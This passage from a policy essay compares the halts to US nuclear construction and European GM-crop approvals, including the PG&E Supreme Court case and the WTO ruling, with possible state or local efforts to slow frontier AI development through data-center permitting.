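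The Clamshell Alliance failed to stop the Seabrook plant in New Hampshire, as Pfeiffer says, but the plant didn't open until 1990, 14 years after construction began. The delay bankrupted its main owner in 1988, because the company had borrowed heavily for the plant and it earned nothing until it opened. The owners never finished a planned second reactor.

### California's moratorium in the Supreme Court

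In 1976, California imposed a formal moratorium on new nuclear plants until the federal government approved a proven way to permanently dispose of highly radioactive waste. Legislators passed it as an alternative to Proposition 15, a stricter ballot measure that cited danger to people and land. Voters rejected the proposition that June.

Two utilities sued, arguing that Congress had made nuclear safety a federal matter, so California could not stop a plant that federal regulators considered safe. A trial judge agreed, but an appeals court reversed the decision. In *Pacific Gas & Electric Co. v. State Energy Resources Conservation and Development Commission* (1983), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously upheld the moratorium, which surprised many observers (Tarlock, *California Need Not Go Nuclear*, 1983).

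Justice Byron White's opinion divides authority over reactors by purpose. The federal government controls radiation safety, while states decide whether they need more power, what kind of plant should supply it, where it should go and what customers should pay. White wrote that federal law would have displaced a moratorium "grounded in safety concerns", even if California had only wanted to wait until the federal government resolved those concerns.

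California said its reason for the moratorium was economic. Without a place to send their waste, reactors could run out of storage space and have to shut down, leaving customers to pay for idle plants. Justice White accepted this explanation and declined to look for a hidden motive. He wrote that legislators vote for the same bill for different reasons, and that California could have stopped the plants by refusing each one on economic grounds. He added that Congress could take that power away if a state misused it.

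The ruling shows how a state might defend a pause on data centers if Congress made AI safety an exclusively federal matter. State officials would have a good precedent if they cited a shortage of electricity or water, but could lose if they cited the danger of AI. That would reward officials for citing shortages when their real concern is AI, a practice that some critics of these indirect routes find dishonest. Congress could also remove the state's power to decide where data centers are built, which it never did for reactors.

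California's moratorium is still in force fifty years later because the United States has no permanent disposal site for spent nuclear fuel. Legislators tied its end to an event outside their control, much as the Sanders bill would. Reactors that already had approval could open, and the Diablo Canyon plant still runs. The law may have prevented few plants in its first decades, since utilities nationwide had stopped ordering reactors by 1979.

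### What the nuclear halt changed

The halt in orders mainly affected utilities and the companies that built reactors for them. Coal plants supplied much of the growth in electricity during the 1980s, and gas plants did later. Nuclear output kept rising because utilities finished many of the reactors already on order and then ran them better. Between 1990 and 2003, the number of operable reactors fell from 112 to 104, but their output rose by 32%.

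Other countries kept building reactors, but nuclear power generally did not boom there either. Origins' *The Unkept Promise of Nuclear Power* counts 420 operating reactors worldwide in 1989 and 443 in 2019. The main exception is China, whose reactors generated 62% as much electricity as American ones by 2025, up from almost nothing in the early 1990s.

Federal loan guarantees, tax credits and worries about gas prices and climate change persuaded a few utilities to order reactors again around 2008. By then the industry had lost much of its skilled workforce. The owners of a South Carolina project abandoned it in 2017 after spending $9 billion. The two new reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia cost about $35 billion, more than twice the original $14 billion estimate. Pielke reports that the second reactor was cheaper to build than the first, which suggests that workers were relearning the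 job as they went.

### How European GM approvals stopped

GM crops carry genes that scientists have inserted, often to make the plant resist insects or survive a weedkiller. In the late 1990s, a company that wanted to sell one in Europe applied to one national government. If that government approved and others objected, the European Commission, the EU's executive, drafted a decision for national officials to vote on. If the officials could not agree, the question went to ministers. If ministers failed to decide within three months, the Commission was supposed to approve the crop itself.

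The last approvals under this system came in 1998, soon after the mad cow disease scandal had damaged Europeans' trust in food regulators. In June 1999 Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg declared that they would try to suspend new approvals until the EU had rules for labeling and tracing GM products. Together they had 30 of the 87 votes among ministers, and 26 were enough to block a decision. Seven other countries promised to be very cautious about approving anything. The Commission could still have forced approvals through after a deadlock, but it mostly stopped forwarding applications.

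This was a de facto moratorium in the strict sense, because companies could still apply, scientists still reviewed the applications, and no official had to sign a refusal that a company could challenge in court.

### The WTO case

The United States, Canada and Argentina, which all grew GM crops for export, complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 2003. The EU denied that it had a moratorium. In 2006 a WTO panel ruled that one had existed from June 1999 until at least August 2003, and that it had caused "undue delay" in approving products. The panel found such delay in 24 of the 27 applications it examined. It rejected the EU's argument that officials could hold up applications while waiting for better legislation. It also ruled against bans by six countries because the bans were not based on proper risk assessments.

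The panel objected to officials leaving applications undecided. It did not decide whether GM crops were safe, or whether Europe could require strict approval before sale. By the time it ruled, the moratorium had ended. The EU had adopted its labeling and tracing rules in 2003, and in May 2004 the Commission approved imports of an insect-resistant sweet corn. The trade complaint probably added pressure, but the new rules let the Commission resume approvals without admitting that the critics were right.

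### Planting after 2004

Europe resumed approving GM crops for import, but EU farmers still plant hardly any. The only one they grow commercially is an insect-resistant maize approved in 1998, and almost all of it is grown in Spain and Portugal. In 2010 the Commission approved a potato that the German company BASF had developed to make industrial starch. BASF withdrew it two years later and moved its plant science headquarters to North Carolina. The American seed company Pioneer applied in 2001 to sell another insect-resistant maize for planting. An EU court ruled in 2013 that the Commission had unlawfully failed to act on the application, but the EU still didn't approve the maize.

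In 2015 the EU let member countries ban the planting of GM crops it had approved as safe. They could justify a ban by citing land use, farm policy or economic effects, but could not simply reject the EU's assessment of health and environmental risks. This division resembles the one in the California case. Within months, 17 countries and four regions had opted out for at least part of their territory.

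The moratorium hurt European plant scientists and seed companies most. A 2003 study for the European Commission found that applications for GM field trials had fallen by 76% since 1998. European farmers kept using conventional seed and pesticides. They also kept feeding their livestock GM soybeans from the Americas, because the EU had approved the main variety before the moratorium.

Farmers outside Europe planted far more GM crops. ISAAA, an organization that promotes the technology, counted about 28 million hectares worldwide in 1998, 81 million in 2004 and 190 million in 2019. Europe's total never reached 150,000 hectares, which is less than 0.1% of the 2019 world total.

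Europe slowed some development abroad through its power as a customer. American maize growers lost most of their European sales because their shipments could contain varieties that the EU had not approved. In 2004 Monsanto shelved a weedkiller-resistant wheat after farmers in the United States and Canada warned that foreign buyers would refuse it. Regulators in both countries had not yet decided whether to allow planting.

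In 2018 the EU's highest court ruled that the old GM law covered gene editing, a newer technology that can change a plant's own DNA without adding genes from another species. More than seven years later, in December 2025, negotiators for the member countries and the European Parliament agreed on a law that loosens the rules for these new genomic techniques. It exempts edited plants from most GM requirements if conventional breeding could also have produced them, and leaves other edited plants under stricter rules.

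### Speed, mobility and capital in AI

GM seed companies lost sales during Europe's six-year de facto moratorium, but the maize they wanted to sell in 2004 was much like the maize of 1998. Frontier AI changes far faster. If a developer's computing power grows fourfold a year, it grows about 4,000-fold in six years. A year of hearings can therefore set an AI developer back further than it set back a nuclear utility, which gives the developer a stronger reason to go elsewhere.

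Because data centers are built quickly, their developers are also less exposed to the kind of rule changes that hurt reactors. If a major rule change came every four years, a twelve-year reactor project would go through three, while a two-year data center project would have an even chance of avoiding them. At a 10% rate, interest during construction adds about 10% to the cost of a two-year project, compared with 87% for a twelve-year one. A data center campus can also open one building at a time and start earning money before it is finished.

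Koomey and colleagues contrast reactors, which are built on site, with solar panels, which are mass-produced in factories and keep getting cheaper. AI data centers involve both kinds of production, but chips and other factory-made equipment make up most of their cost. Unlike a delayed reactor, a data center campus that has to wait for a permit can open with better chips than its developer first planned, because chips keep improving in the meantime.

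Location matters less for AI than for either older technology. A model trained in Texas can serve users in New York or Paris, whereas a reactor in France can't supply California. Europe's GM rules affected growers abroad because officials could stop their grain at the border. Permits and grid rules lack that reach because they apply only where developers build. A court order against selling a model in a large market would affect developers elsewhere, much as the GM rules affected foreign growers, and a European copyright judgment that covered the model itself might do the same.

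AI most resembles nuclear power in its dependence on investors. Utilities tolerated lawsuits and new rules while they expected electricity demand to double every ten years, then cancelled reactors when demand growth slowed. If AI revenue disappointed investors, developers might abandon sites that they would fight for today. In *What can history teach us about data center resistance?*, Zweifel-Keegan notes that American railroad companies also built ahead of demand, and many later failed. This history gives some support to Karpf's hope that investors will lose faith in AI, but an oil embargo and a weaker economy caused the slowdown in electricity demand, rather than opponents of nuclear power.

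### Strategic value and substitutes

Strategic importance did not save American nuclear power. After the oil shock, the United States aimed for 1,000 reactors by 2000, according to *How we did not learn to stop worrying and love nuclear power*, but it had 104 that year. France pursued a similar goal and built dozens of reactors in about two decades, with one state-owned utility and a strong central government. President Trump's support for AI may therefore achieve less than he hopes while states and counties control land and electricity. The US Navy kept building reactors for its ships throughout the civilian halt, and military AI projects would probably continue through a halt to civilian AI.

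Most people could also do without nuclear power and GM crops and lose little. Electricity from coal runs a refrigerator just as well, and few shoppers could taste the difference between GM and conventional maize. But a company or army that had to use last year's AI model while its rivals used a better one would notice quickly. As the gap grew, politicians who had ordered the stop would face pressure from people who had barely cared about it at first.

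### Where the comparison fails

Both histories are about how widely a technology was used, whereas slowing frontier AI means delaying when somebody first builds a more capable system. Europe could keep GM crops out of nearly all its fields without stopping American seed companies from developing new ones. Similarly, a country with few data centers could still be home to a company that trains the world's best model. Less use can slow research by reducing revenue and experience. *How we did not learn to stop worrying and love nuclear power* argues that Three Mile Island stifled innovation in nuclear physics as well as construction. But a leading AI developer can learn a great deal from one large site.

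These two cases are also famous because opponents got much of what they wanted, so judging by them overstates how well such campaigns usually work. Zweifel-Keegan writes that Minnesota farmers toppled transmission towers in the 1970s and delayed a power line for years, but that the utilities still finished it. In 2008 New York stopped issuing permits for large-scale fracking, which extracts gas by injecting high-pressure fluid into rock, and it later made the ban permanent. Drillers went to Pennsylvania, and American gas production rose to record levels. An AI developer that cannot build in New York could similarly build in another state.
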